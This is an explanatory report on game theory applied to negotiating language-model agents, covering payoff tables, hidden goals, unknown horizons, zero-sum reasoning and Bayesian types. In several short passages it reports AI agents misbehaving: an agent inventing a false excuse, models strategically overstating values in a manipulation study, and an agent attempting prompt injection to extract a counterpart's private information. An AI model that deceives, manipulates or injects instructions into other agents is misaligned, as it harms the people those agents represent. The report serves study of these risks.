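# Strategic interaction between language-model agents under hidden goals, unknown length and manipulation

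## What game theory assumes and what these agents do not know

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people, firms or programs decide. In the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. That number, called the player's payoff, measures how good the outcome is for that player, based on whatever the player cares about, so it need not reflect money or self-interest.

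The players here are language-model agents, systems in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) chooses actions and writes messages to pursue an assigned goal. In July 2026, agents were already negotiating supplier contracts while companies were still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and no human intervened once trading had begun. Saying that such an agent "knows" or "wants" something need only mean that its choices depend on it.

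### One deal between two purchasing agents

Two manufacturers, A and B, swap surplus parts, and each has a purchasing agent. An agent can honour the deal by sending parts of the agreed grade, or shade it by sending slightly worse ones. Each agent ships before receiving the other's parts, so neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B honours | B shades |
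|---|---|---|
| **A honours** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A shades** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B honours, A gets 3 by honouring and 5 by shading. If B shades, A gets 0 by honouring and 1 by shading. Shading is better for A either way, so game theorists say it dominates. The same is true for B, so both shade and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had honoured.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the exact payoffs matter less than their order. An agent's payoff must be highest when it shades alone, followed by mutual honouring, then mutual shading, and lowest when it honours alone.

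Mutual shading is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An agent that switches to honouring while the other keeps shading lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual honouring is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by shading. Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

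In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The parts swap is a general-sum game, since the two payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on what the agents do. In such a game, the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a teaching text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls these situations mixed-motive and counts most real-world interactions among them. A single negotiation can involve both shared and conflicting interests. In one of Anthropic's test markets, an agent running a strong model sold a broken folding bike for $65; in another, a weaker model's agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The $27 difference is a pure transfer from one side to the other, but a failed negotiation can leave both sides worse off.

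### Taking the assumptions away

Besides the payoff table, textbook analysis assumes that each player is rational and knows how the other values the outcomes. It also assumes that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge*.

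A player has imperfect information when it has not seen some of the moves, as with the shipments that cross on the road. This is easy to handle with standard theory. The harder problem for purchasing agents is incomplete information, which means not knowing some of the facts that define the game, such as the other player's payoffs.

**The other's goals.** In the single deal above, A's agent can ignore B's goals when choosing its move, because shading gives it a higher payoff whether B honours or shades. But without knowing those goals, it cannot predict whether it will get 5 or 1. With slightly different payoffs, B's goals also affect which move is best. Suppose that company A cares about its reputation, so that shading while B honours is worth only 2 to it instead of 5. A's agent now does best by matching B's move. If it knows that B has the original payoffs, it can reason that B will shade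 and that it should shade too, because honouring would get it 0. Both then get 1, so the dilemma remains.

If A's agent does not know B's payoffs, it cannot infer that B will shade and has to estimate how likely that is. If it thinks B will honour with probability *p*, then honouring is worth 3*p* to A and shading is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so honouring is better when *p* is above one half. The payoff table does not give *p*, so anyone analysing the game has to explain where it comes from.

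**The other's beliefs.** If both companies care about reputation in the same way and each agent knows the other's payoffs, mutual honouring becomes a Nash equilibrium, but mutual shading is also one. Each agent should honour only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, so each agent's choice depends on what it believes the other will do.

Suppose A's agent knows B's payoffs but thinks B's agent still believes A would earn 5 by shading. A's agent should then expect B to shade in self-defence, and so should shade first. Both companies end up with 1, even though both prefer an honest swap and A's agent knows that B does. Knowing what B wants is therefore not enough for A's agent to predict what B will do. One reassuring message may not fix this, because A's agent must also judge whether B's agent believed it, and B's agent must judge whether A's agent will count on that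 belief.

The **horizon** is the number of rounds an interaction will last. In this example, the companies swap parts every month under the original payoffs. If both agents know that the twelfth swap is the last, they have no later business to protect, so both shade. The same reasoning then applies to the eleventh swap and every earlier one, which is called backward induction. Without a known last swap, this reasoning has no starting point. An agent that shades now gains 2 points this month (5 instead of 3) but may lose 2 points in every later month (1 instead of 3) if its partner retaliates permanently.

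John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, recognized the difference almost at once. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, he distinguished repetition with a fixed end from indefinite repetition, which he said amounts to a game with a fixed probability of stopping at each stage. Players in that model do not know when the game will end, but they know the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. An agent is worse off than Nash's players if it has no idea whether that chance is 99 per cent or 20 per cent, or if its partner knows when the game will end and does not tell it.

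### What counts as manipulation

The other side can exploit an agent that does not know these things. Manipulation here means steering another agent's beliefs or actions in ways that harm it, either through false, misleading or selective signals or through moves chosen to exploit how it adapts. Such moves can work without any false statements. If B's agent reliably forgives one bad shipment after two good ones, A's agent can send a bad shipment every third time indefinitely.

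Philosophers have not agreed on a general definition of manipulation. The main candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) are influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Each has counterexamples; nagging, for instance, can be manipulative without involving a trick. The definition above is closest to trickery, which suits the strategic setting because open pressure works differently there. An open threat to take one's business elsewhere changes the payoffs, and the other agent can reason about it like any other fact.

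This report's definition of manipulation is also close to the one experimenters use. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) counts influence as manipulative when it distorts, withholds or structures information in ways that undermine an informed decision. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which appeals to checkable evidence, and from coercion, which restricts what the target can do. It judges only outputs and makes no claim about a model's intentions, which is sensible because nobody can reliably infer them. The definition comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which studied human targets and held that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it subverts that person's reasoning. It is less clear that a purchasing agent can be wronged in this way, but the company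 behind it can lose money, so the definition here includes cost.

A high asking price in ordinary bargaining is not manipulation, because it is an offer and nobody takes it for a report of the lowest price the seller would accept. The seller's agent for the folding bike asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Inventing a rival bidder would have been manipulation. The distinction is not always clear. In one task that Zaman and colleagues built, two agents each declare how much they value a stock of 100 tokens and receive shares in proportion to their declarations. A declaration more than 10 per cent above the agent's true value counts as manipulation. But if both sides expect inflated figures, an inflated figure may mislead nobody, so a rule like this will classify some ordinary haggling as manipulation.

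Language-model agents also err differently from the players game theory assumes. One of Anthropic's agents made up an excuse for a late reply, saying that it had been busy moving into a new place, and gained no obvious advantage from it. One way to tell strategic falsehoods from errors is to change the payoff from a falsehood. Zaman and colleagues set the penalty for misstatement in the token task at 0, 80 and 250. Five of their six models overstated less often as the penalty rose, as expected if they were lying strategically. The sixth, a Llama model, hardly responded. Its overstatements could be a habit or a failure to take in the penalty, and the count of false statements alone would not show which.

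In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its own operator. An agent tried this to extract private information from its counterpart in one of more than 180,000 negotiations run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Financial Times story. A manipulated agent still pursues its own goal, though with bad information or bad expectations, whereas a successful injection replaces the goal, so that B's agent in effect starts playing for A. No strategy within the game accounts for a player changing sides. Manipulation and injection arrive through the same channel, and one message can attempt both.

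### What is peculiar to language-model agents

Human negotiators also hide their goals and bluff, but some of the difficulty with language-model agents comes from how they are built. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, calls outside tools and tracks the state of a task.

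The goal usually arrives in a system prompt, standing instructions that the other side does not see. In Project Deal, the contents of each prompt came from a chat of less than ten minutes with an employee. A chat that short gives little information, so an agent may not know its own payoffs, a problem the three removals above did not cover. Even the one-shot dilemma, the least demanding argument in the subject, requires each player to know its own payoffs. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later market in which agents traded books, an agent's ranking of ten books after a five-minute chat agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented.

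Even an agent that could see its partner's prompt could not be sure how the partner would behave, because training also affects this. In Project Deal, employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices after Anthropic controlled for their higher initial asking prices. The model an agent ran on mattered much more, so a partner who read the instruction "negotiate hard" would have learned little about how the agent would bargain.

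The table also limits agents to two actions. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the possible moves for agents using ordinary language are all the texts they might write, which nobody can list in advance. An agent can propose a discount, a joint order or a new way of settling disputes, none of which appears in the game its designer had in mind.

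Standard game theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember their own moves even if they are unsure what others did. A language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next and depends on the harness to supply the history. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's example of the absent-minded driver shows the problem this can cause. A driver approaches two motorway exits and cannot tell them apart. Turning off at the first gives a payoff of 0, turning off at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. If the driver plans ahead and considers only always turning off or never turning off, the better plan is never to turn off, which guarantees 1. But on reaching an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, expects 2 from turning off, and abandons the plan. This conflict cannot arise with perfect recall, but it can arise for a purchasing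 agent that cannot tell its first swap with B from its fifth.

The two agents may also be copies of one model, as in two of the four Project Deal markets, which ran entirely on Claude Opus 4.5. The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's move and holds the other's fixed. This is a strange assumption for two copies under similar instructions, because whatever tips one towards shading will probably tip the other. If their choices always matched, the only possible outcomes would be 3, 3 (both honour) and 1, 1 (both shade), and honouring would look much better. But owners write different prompts and models answer with some randomness, so the link between the copies' choices is loose and shouldn't simply be assumed.

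Finally, an operator can end a session, replace the model or wipe the history without telling either agent. The agents then don't know how long the game will last, and they aren't given even a probability that it will continue. They may cope badly with this. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, but had trouble when they had to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals, as they would in a repeated game.

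### Four views and three questions

Researchers and designers respond to these problems in four ways. Some have the agent plan as if the other side meant it harm and take the maximin choice, the one whose worst result is as good as possible (in the table, shading, which guarantees a payoff of 1). Others extend the theory, following John Harsanyi, who represented a player's hidden goals and beliefs as a "type" and had the other players assign probabilities to the possible types. A third group measures what a given model does in a given setting instead of inferring it from what a rational player would do. A fourth changes the rules of the encounter so that less depends on what the agents know. For example, Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must keep, according to 凤凰网.

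They differ on three questions. The first is whether agents can infer each other's goals from behaviour and then act on what they infer. If they cannot, probabilities over types are of little practical use to them. The second is whether an unknown end supports cooperation, as Nash's remarks suggest it can, or gives each side a reason to take what it can before the session closes. The third is whether agents that can write anything to each other without penalty use their messages to inform or mostly to manipulate. An agent that assumes it faces an opponent will ignore every message, and if B's agent was telling the truth about wanting an honest swap, each company loses 2 points a month as a result.

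## The case for treating the other agent as an opponent

A purchasing agent that knows nothing about its partner's goals can still work out the worst result of each of its moves and choose the move whose worst result is best, called the maximin choice. The strongest argument for treating the other agent as an opponent is that, in a zero-sum game, a competent opponent can prevent the purchasing agent from expecting more than this choice guarantees.

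### What the minimax theorem offers

In the game of matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins a point from B if the choices match and loses a point to B if they differ. The table shows A's payoff, and B's is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **A plays tails** | −1 | 1 |

If A always plays heads, B will play tails once it notices, and win every time. A does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If A plays heads with probability *q*, its expected payoff is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, when B plays heads, and 1 − 2*q* when B plays tails. These are negatives of each other, so one is a loss unless both are zero. A can therefore rule out an expected loss only by setting *q* to one half, which gives it an expected payoff of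 0 whatever B does. B can also play heads half the time, which keeps A from expecting more than 0.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' calculations always meet like this. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the highest expected payoff that A can guarantee equals the lowest to which B can hold it. If *g*(*x*, *y*) is A's expected payoff when A uses the mixed strategy *x* and B uses *y*, then

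max over *x* of [min over *y* of *g*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *g*(*x*, *y*)].

The left side is A's maximin payoff, the right side is the minimax payoff, and their shared value is called the value of the game. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes it as a fair amount for A to pay B for the right to play. The theorem depends on letting both agents randomize. Without randomization, the most A could guarantee in matching pennies would be −1, and the lowest payoff B could hold A to would be 1.

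Treating the other agent as an opponent is attractive when that agent is a stranger, because it requires little knowledge of them. A's 50:50 mixture earns 0 on average whether B plays at random or has read A's system prompt, so A doesn't need to model what B believes.

A can also ignore B's messages, because B gains only when A loses and so has no reason to send anything that would help A. A harness that never passes B's text to the model also keeps out any prompt injection hidden in it. Where the agents' interests partly agree, even cheap talk (messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs) can be worth reading.

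The number of rounds doesn't matter either, because the same mixture earns an expected 0 in every round, provided that each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Ordinary code in the harness can make the draws independent by using a random-number generator.

Zero-sum games also avoid the problem of choosing between equilibria, which arose in the parts swap when both companies cared about their reputations and honouring and shading were both equilibria. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, A does equally well in all of them, and A's strategy from one combined with B's strategy from another is also an equilibrium, so the two sides don't need to coordinate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example from a game that isn't zero-sum, Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different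 composers. When the group paired agents that had trained separately with a learning algorithm called LOLA, they often ended up with results that were worse for both than another available outcome.

The 50:50 mixture never profits from an opponent's mistakes. If B plays heads 70 per cent of the time, A could earn 0.4 a round by always playing heads, but the mixture still earns 0. Renault derives a remedy, still based on worst-case reasoning, from work that David Blackwell published in 1956. A's regret for not having always played heads is what heads would have earned against B's actual moves minus what A did earn. Some strategies drive average regret towards zero against any opponent, with a bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Against a B that favours heads, such a strategy would eventually earn about 0.4 a round, and A would not need to know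 why B favours heads.

### Zero-sum games in training and testing

Researchers used zero-sum games to train AI well before language models. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo both learned by playing against themselves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. At the end of each game, one side received 1 and the other −1, or both received 0. After training on all three games, one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 44.5 per cent on eight reasoning benchmarks, up from 34.0 per cent.

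A model's reasoning seems to improve more when its opponent keeps improving too. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. They concluded that it had learned to exploit the opponent's habits. In self-play, the win rate stayed close to 50 per cent because both sides improved together.

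This is good evidence that competition can teach reasoning, but weaker evidence about how to train a negotiator. In the negotiation game, one side's final reward was always the negative of the other's, so a model could learn to come out ahead but got no credit for finding a trade that left both sides better off. Liu and colleagues tested their models on reasoning problems and unfamiliar games, which leaves open whether a model trained this way would treat a trading partner as an opponent. They suggest studying cooperative games in later work.

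Tests have also tended to treat the other agent as an opponent. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models of the GPT-4 generation on ten games, six of them zero-sum. The models almost always lost to a standard search program at games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect-4, where nothing is hidden or left to chance, but they were competitive at games with hidden information or luck. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but the benchmark's main score is still instructive because it measures a model's margin over its opponent even in games that are not zero-sum. If a model earns *S* in total and its opponent earns *O*, the model's score is (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

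### When interests are only partly opposed

In a single parts swap, the maximin choice is to shade, which is the better move anyway. But shading can be the worse choice when the swaps repeat. Suppose B's agent plays tit-for-tat, the standard opponent in Duan and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma. It honours the first deal and then copies A's previous move. Over ten swaps, A earns 14 by always shading (5 once, then 1 nine times) and 30 by always honouring the deal (3 each time).

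The shading agent beats its partner by 14 points to 9. With these payoffs, the GTBench formula would give it (14 − 9) / (14 + 9), or about 0.22, whereas two agents that honoured every deal and earned 30 points each would score 0. Duan and colleagues separately examine the efficiency of play in repeated games, but an agent that a developer trained or selected on the margin alone would come to prefer a 14–9 win to a 30–30 tie.

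The regret-based strategies don't fix this, because regret compares A's moves with the alternatives while holding B's moves fixed. If both sides honour ten times, A's regret for not shading is 2 points a swap, since shading would have earned 5 each time if B had kept honouring. But a tit-for-tat partner would have stopped honouring once A shaded. To bring its regret to zero, A has to stop honouring in all but a vanishing share of the swaps, and so gives up the 30 points from honouring all ten.

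Maximin can also fail in a single deal. In the version where both companies care about their reputations, a maximin agent still shades, because honouring risks a payoff of 0. Two maximin agents would therefore miss the equilibrium in which both honour, even though neither wanted to cheat.

This reasoning goes wrong because the minimax theorem combines two claims that need different information. The first is that A can guarantee a certain payoff. This holds whatever B wants, and A needs to know only its own payoffs. The second is that A can't expect more, which holds only if B is trying to push A's payoff down. B is doing that in matching pennies, but in the parts swap B just wants good parts at low cost, and A could get 3. Calling an encounter zero-sum therefore means claiming to know the other side's goals, which A's agent was assumed not to know.

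The term "zero-sum" adds to the confusion. Demski (2020), in *"Zero Sum" Is a Misnomer*, points out that payoffs have no natural scale. They record one player's preferences, so adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the game unchanged. In matching pennies, Demski gives Alice 100 for a match and 0 otherwise, and gives Bob 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The payoffs then add up to 100 in some cells and 1 in others, but the same strategies are still best. Under any such rescaling, whatever is better for one player is still worse for the other. Demski suggests the term "completely adversarial" for games in which no possible outcome is an improvement for one player without being worse for another.

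The parts swap fails this test because both companies prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, and rescaling the payoffs can't change that. Sums of money can mislead in the same way. The $27 gap between the folding bike's two prices was a transfer of dollars, but a dollar may matter much more to one side than the other.

Part of a negotiation can still be completely adversarial. Demski's example comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which each side first commits to a threat it will carry out if talks fail, then makes its demand. If both sides are sure to reach an efficient agreement, the threats only affect which agreement they reach, and their interests on that question are opposed. An agent that is certain of a deal and has only the price left to settle is in a similar position. The zero-sum analysis fits that stage well, as long as the agent is right that the deal will go through.

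### A secret in a zero-sum game

The horizon can matter even when the players' interests are wholly opposed. It didn't matter in matching pennies because neither side had anything to hide. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began studying repeated games in which a player may know something the other doesn't, and Renault works through one of their basic examples. It has two possible payoff tables, [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and each is the true one with probability one half. Only the player who wants a high payoff learns which is true. The same table applies in every round, and the players see each other's moves.

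Suppose A's agent is trying to spy on B, and B loses whatever A gains. B's company keeps two folders of price data, only one of which is useful to A. Only A knows which one. Each day B's agent locks one folder and leaves the other open, and A's agent tries one of the two. B can see which folder A's agent tried, but not whether the contents were useful.

| | B leaves folder 1 open | B leaves folder 2 open |
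|---|---|---|
| **A tries folder 1** | 1 if folder 1 is the useful one, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| **A tries folder 2** | 0 | 1 if folder 2 is the useful one, otherwise 0 |

If there is only one day, A should try the useful folder. Suppose B leaves folder 1 open with probability *y*. A then succeeds with probability *y* if folder 1 is the useful one and with probability 1 − *y* if folder 2 is. Each case is equally likely, so A's overall chance of success is ½*y* + ½(1 − *y*), which is ½ for every *y*. B therefore can't reduce it by changing *y*, and A can't do better because trying the useless folder gains nothing. The one-round value is ½, which A gets by acting on its secret knowledge of which folder is useful.

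Over many days this plan works badly. B can infer from A's first attempt which folder matters and keep it locked from then on, so A earns ½ on the first day and nothing afterwards. A does better if it acts as though it had no secret and chooses a folder by coin toss each day. It then tries the useful folder half the time and expects ½ × ½*y* + ½ × ½(1 − *y*), or ¼, whatever B does. B learns nothing from watching, so A can keep earning ¼ a day.

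Aumann and Maschler proved that A can't do better than this in the long run. Suppose B assigns probability *p* to folder 1 being the useful one. If A ignores its secret, the two sides are in effect playing the average of the two tables, which has *p* in one corner, 1 − *p* in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere. The value of that game is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when *p* is ½.

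A could leak some information, but B's possible new beliefs must average out to its old one. If A's behaviour moved B's belief to ¾ or ¼ with equal chances, A could then earn only 3/16 a day by hiding the rest of its secret. A also can't keep using the secret without leaking it. B's belief can move only so far before it reaches certainty, so in a long game A's play must end up almost independent of what A knows.

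The general result uses an operation called concavification. It starts with the curve that shows, for each belief *p*, what A can earn by ignoring its secret, and replaces it with the lowest curve that has no dips and never falls below the original. The height of the new curve at B's starting belief is the long-run value. In the folder game the original curve has no dips, so hiding everything is best. In another of Renault's examples, A earns 0 in the long run by revealing either everything or nothing, but earns 1 by using a lottery that shifts B's belief from ½ to ¾ or ¼ and revealing no more after that. How much A should reveal therefore depends on the payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the formula for what A can guarantee beyond the long-run average to many other ways of scoring the long run.

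In a short game, the right amount to reveal also depends on the number of rounds. If A knows there will be exactly ten days, it can toss a coin for nine of them and go for the useful folder on the last, when B has no time left to react. The expected total is 9 × ¼ + ½ = 2.75, compared with 2.5 if A hides its secret to the end and 0.5 if it uses the secret from the first day. But A has to know which day is the last. If B can close the session without warning, A may never get to use its secret, and if A uses it too early, it earns nothing on the later days.

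If B repeats any fixed mixture every day, A can go for the useful folder each time and average ½, twice the long-run value. To do better, B has to learn from A's moves. Renault describes a method, again based on Blackwell's work, that Kohlberg showed in 1975 is optimal for the uninformed side. B keeps running averages of what it would have lost so far if folder 1 were the useful one and what it would have lost if folder 2 were. It then chooses each day's mixture to keep both averages from settling above ¼.

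This method needs no theory of A's strategy, so it is still a form of worst-case play, though a more elaborate one. But it needs an accurate record of earlier rounds, which the harness has to supply. It also takes time, since the bound on B's average loss exceeds ¼ by 0.2 after 100 days and by 0.02 after 10,000.

In long games with only one secret, the exact length matters little. Neyman and Sorin (2009) proved in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process* that if both sides can guarantee the same long-run value, uncertainty about the length barely changes the average payoff once the expected length is large enough. Their proof also covers cases where one side knows more about the length than the other. In the folder game, A gains a total of ¼ of a point from timing its last move well, which is negligible when averaged over a thousand days.

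When both sides have secrets, the long-run value may not exist. Renault gives an example from Mertens and Zamir (1971) with four possible payoff tables, where each player knows one of the two facts that identify the true table. The infinitely repeated game has no value because the most A can guarantee (the maximin) is −¼, while the lowest payoff B can hold A to (the minimax) is 0. If the game has a known length, it still has a value, which converges to a single number as the length grows.

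That stability disappears when the players know different things about the game's length. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that any number between the maximin and the minimax can be the value of a long but finite game of this kind, if the players' information about the number of rounds differs in a suitable way. In the example with four tables, the value can be anything from −¼ to 0. The theorem doesn't show how large the effect would be in a typical negotiation. But it means that even if A's agent is certain B is an opponent and knows exactly how likely each table is, it may still be unable to work out the game's value without considering what B knows about when the game will end.

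### When the worst case should decide

A defender of worst-case play can accept all of this and still argue that a guarantee is most valuable when a mistake would be ruinous. The formal idea is sound and requires no assumption about the opponent's goals or beliefs. Under Neyman and Sorin's definition, a player can guarantee an average payoff *w* if, for any margin of error, it has a strategy that keeps its average above *w* minus that margin against every possible opponent, once enough rounds have passed. In the repeated parts swap, A can guarantee an average payoff of 1.

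However, always shading is not the only way to secure that 1. These are A's totals over ten swaps:

| | B always shades | B plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **A always shades** | 10 | 14 |
| **A plays tit-for-tat** | 9 | 30 |

If B always shades, A earns one point less by playing tit-for-tat than by always shading, because it honours the first swap. To exploit A a second time, B must first honour a deal while A shades, which earns A 5 points. Tit-for-tat therefore earns at least 9 points over ten swaps whatever B does, and its guaranteed average approaches 1 as the number of swaps grows. By Neyman and Sorin's definition, it guarantees the same long-run minimum average as always shading. Always shading earns A one point more than tit-for-tat if B is hostile, but 16 fewer if B plays tit-for-tat.

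The calculation changes if one bad shipment could destroy the company. Suppose that honouring while B shades costs A 1,000, because faulty parts lead to a recall. Tit-for-tat then risks losing 1,000 on the first swap, and no number of good months will make up for it. Even in the version where A cares about its reputation, honouring is worth the risk only if B is about 99.9 per cent certain to honour too, compared with 50 per cent under the original loss.

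An agent that maximized its expected payoff would be just as cautious here if it had a good estimate of B's reliability. The worst-case rule is most useful when the agent has no such estimate. Telling a partner that is 99.8 per cent reliable from one that is 99.95 per cent reliable takes thousands of deals, and B can behave perfectly for a long time to raise A's estimate before one large betrayal. The worst-case rule ignores the estimate, so it is immune to this manipulation. How often such partners turn up has to be measured, though some agents do sabotage others that hold different goals.

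Even for catastrophic losses, the rule protects A only against moves that somebody included in the table. It also gives no guidance if every option could end in ruin, as when A's factory will close without the parts. The rule is best used to limit exposure. If each order is small enough that A's company could survive one bad shipment, A can find out what kind of partner it has without risking ruin.

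## The case for extending standard theory to cover the unknowns

Small orders let A's agent learn about B at a price it can afford, but it still needs a way to turn what it learns into a probability that B will honour the next deal. John Harsanyi brought such probabilities into game theory in three papers published in 1967 and 1968. Those who want to extend standard theory argue that hidden goals don't call for a new kind of analysis, because Harsanyi's method turns a game with unknown payoffs into a game with known rules in which chance makes one unseen move.

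### From hidden goals to types

Suppose each company in the single parts swap is one of two types. An opportunist has the original payoffs. A careful company has the payoffs from the earlier reputation example, in which shading while its partner honours is worth 2 instead of 5. Each agent knows its own company's type but not its partner's.

Harsanyi adds a random move at the start that draws both agents' types from a probability distribution called the common prior. Suppose each company is careful with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and these odds are common knowledge. Each agent then sees its own type and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, to work out how likely each type of partner is. A strategy now specifies a move for every type the agent might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's move is the best it can make on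 average, given the other agent's strategy.

Opportunists shade whatever they expect the other company to do, because shading dominates for them. If careful companies honour, a careful A meets an honouring partner with probability 0.6. Honouring is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and shading is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so A should honour. The same holds for B, so "honour if careful, shade if not" is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, both companies honour in 36 per cent of meetings, both shade in 16 per cent, and one cheats the other in the remaining 48 per cent.

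"Always shade" is also an equilibrium, as it was when both companies were known to be careful, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. If the chance of a careful company falls to 0.4, honouring is worth at most 1.2 and shading 1.4, so universal shading is the only equilibrium left. In 16 per cent of those meetings, both companies are careful and would prefer an honest swap, but neither risks offering one.

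An agent's own type can also be evidence about its partner's type. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that both companies are careful, a 40 per cent chance that both are opportunists, and a 10 per cent chance of each of the two mixed pairings. Half of all companies are careful, but a careful company has a careful partner with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Honouring is then its better move, with an expected payoff of 2.4 against 1.8. The types of two agents that run on the same model under similar prompts might be correlated in this way.

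Types can cover mistaken beliefs as well as goals. In the earlier case where A's agent wrongly thinks B still believes A is an opportunist, the analyst adds a type of B that is careful but misinformed about A. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a type can, in principle, represent a player's beliefs about payoffs, its beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and so on through every level.

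The theory also predicts how strongly a partner's past behaviour counts as evidence. Suppose there are two swaps, and the chance that a partner is careful is again 0.6. Under one possible plan, only careful companies honour the first swap, and those that honoured it trust each other in the second. An opportunist that follows this plan shades at once and expects 3.4 from the first swap and 1 from the second, or 4.4 in total. If it honours the first swap instead, it expects 1.8 from that swap, but it then passes for careful and expects 3.4 from the second, or 5.2 in total. Opportunists would therefore imitate careful companies, so the plan is not an equilibrium. Honouring the first swap is thus weak evidence that a company is careful when both sides know a second swap is coming.

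### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

The theory's best-known result about bargaining is negative. Suppose a bicycle is worth between $0 and $100 to its seller and between $0 and $100 to its buyer, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. Each side knows only its own value. Trade is worthwhile in half of all meetings. If the two sides traded whenever it was worthwhile, the gain would average $16.67 across all meetings, including those without a trade.

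Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no way of bargaining can guarantee all those trades while meeting three modest requirements. It must be voluntary (nobody expects to lose by taking part), incentive-compatible (nobody gains by acting as if their value were different) and budget-balanced (no outsider has to put in money). The theorem applies whenever the two sides' values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, so that neither side can be sure a deal is worth making.

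Giving both sides a reason to report their values honestly requires an outside subsidy. A buyer has no reason to understate its value if the price it pays depends only on the seller's value, and a seller has no reason to overstate its value if the price it receives depends only on the buyer's. Both conditions hold if the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's. For a bike worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the buyer would pay $40, the seller would receive $60, and a third party would have to supply the other $20. Averaged over all meetings, the subsidy is $16.67, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other efficient scheme can induce honest reports with a smaller subsidy.

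Without the subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. The two sides can reach this limit by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's price. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described, also in 1983, a seller who values the bike at $40 asks $51.67 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they miss a sale that would have produced a $20 gain. Only 28 per cent of meetings end in a sale, although the buyer values the bike more than the seller in 50 per cent of them. The missed sales are those with smaller gains, so the procedure still achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain.

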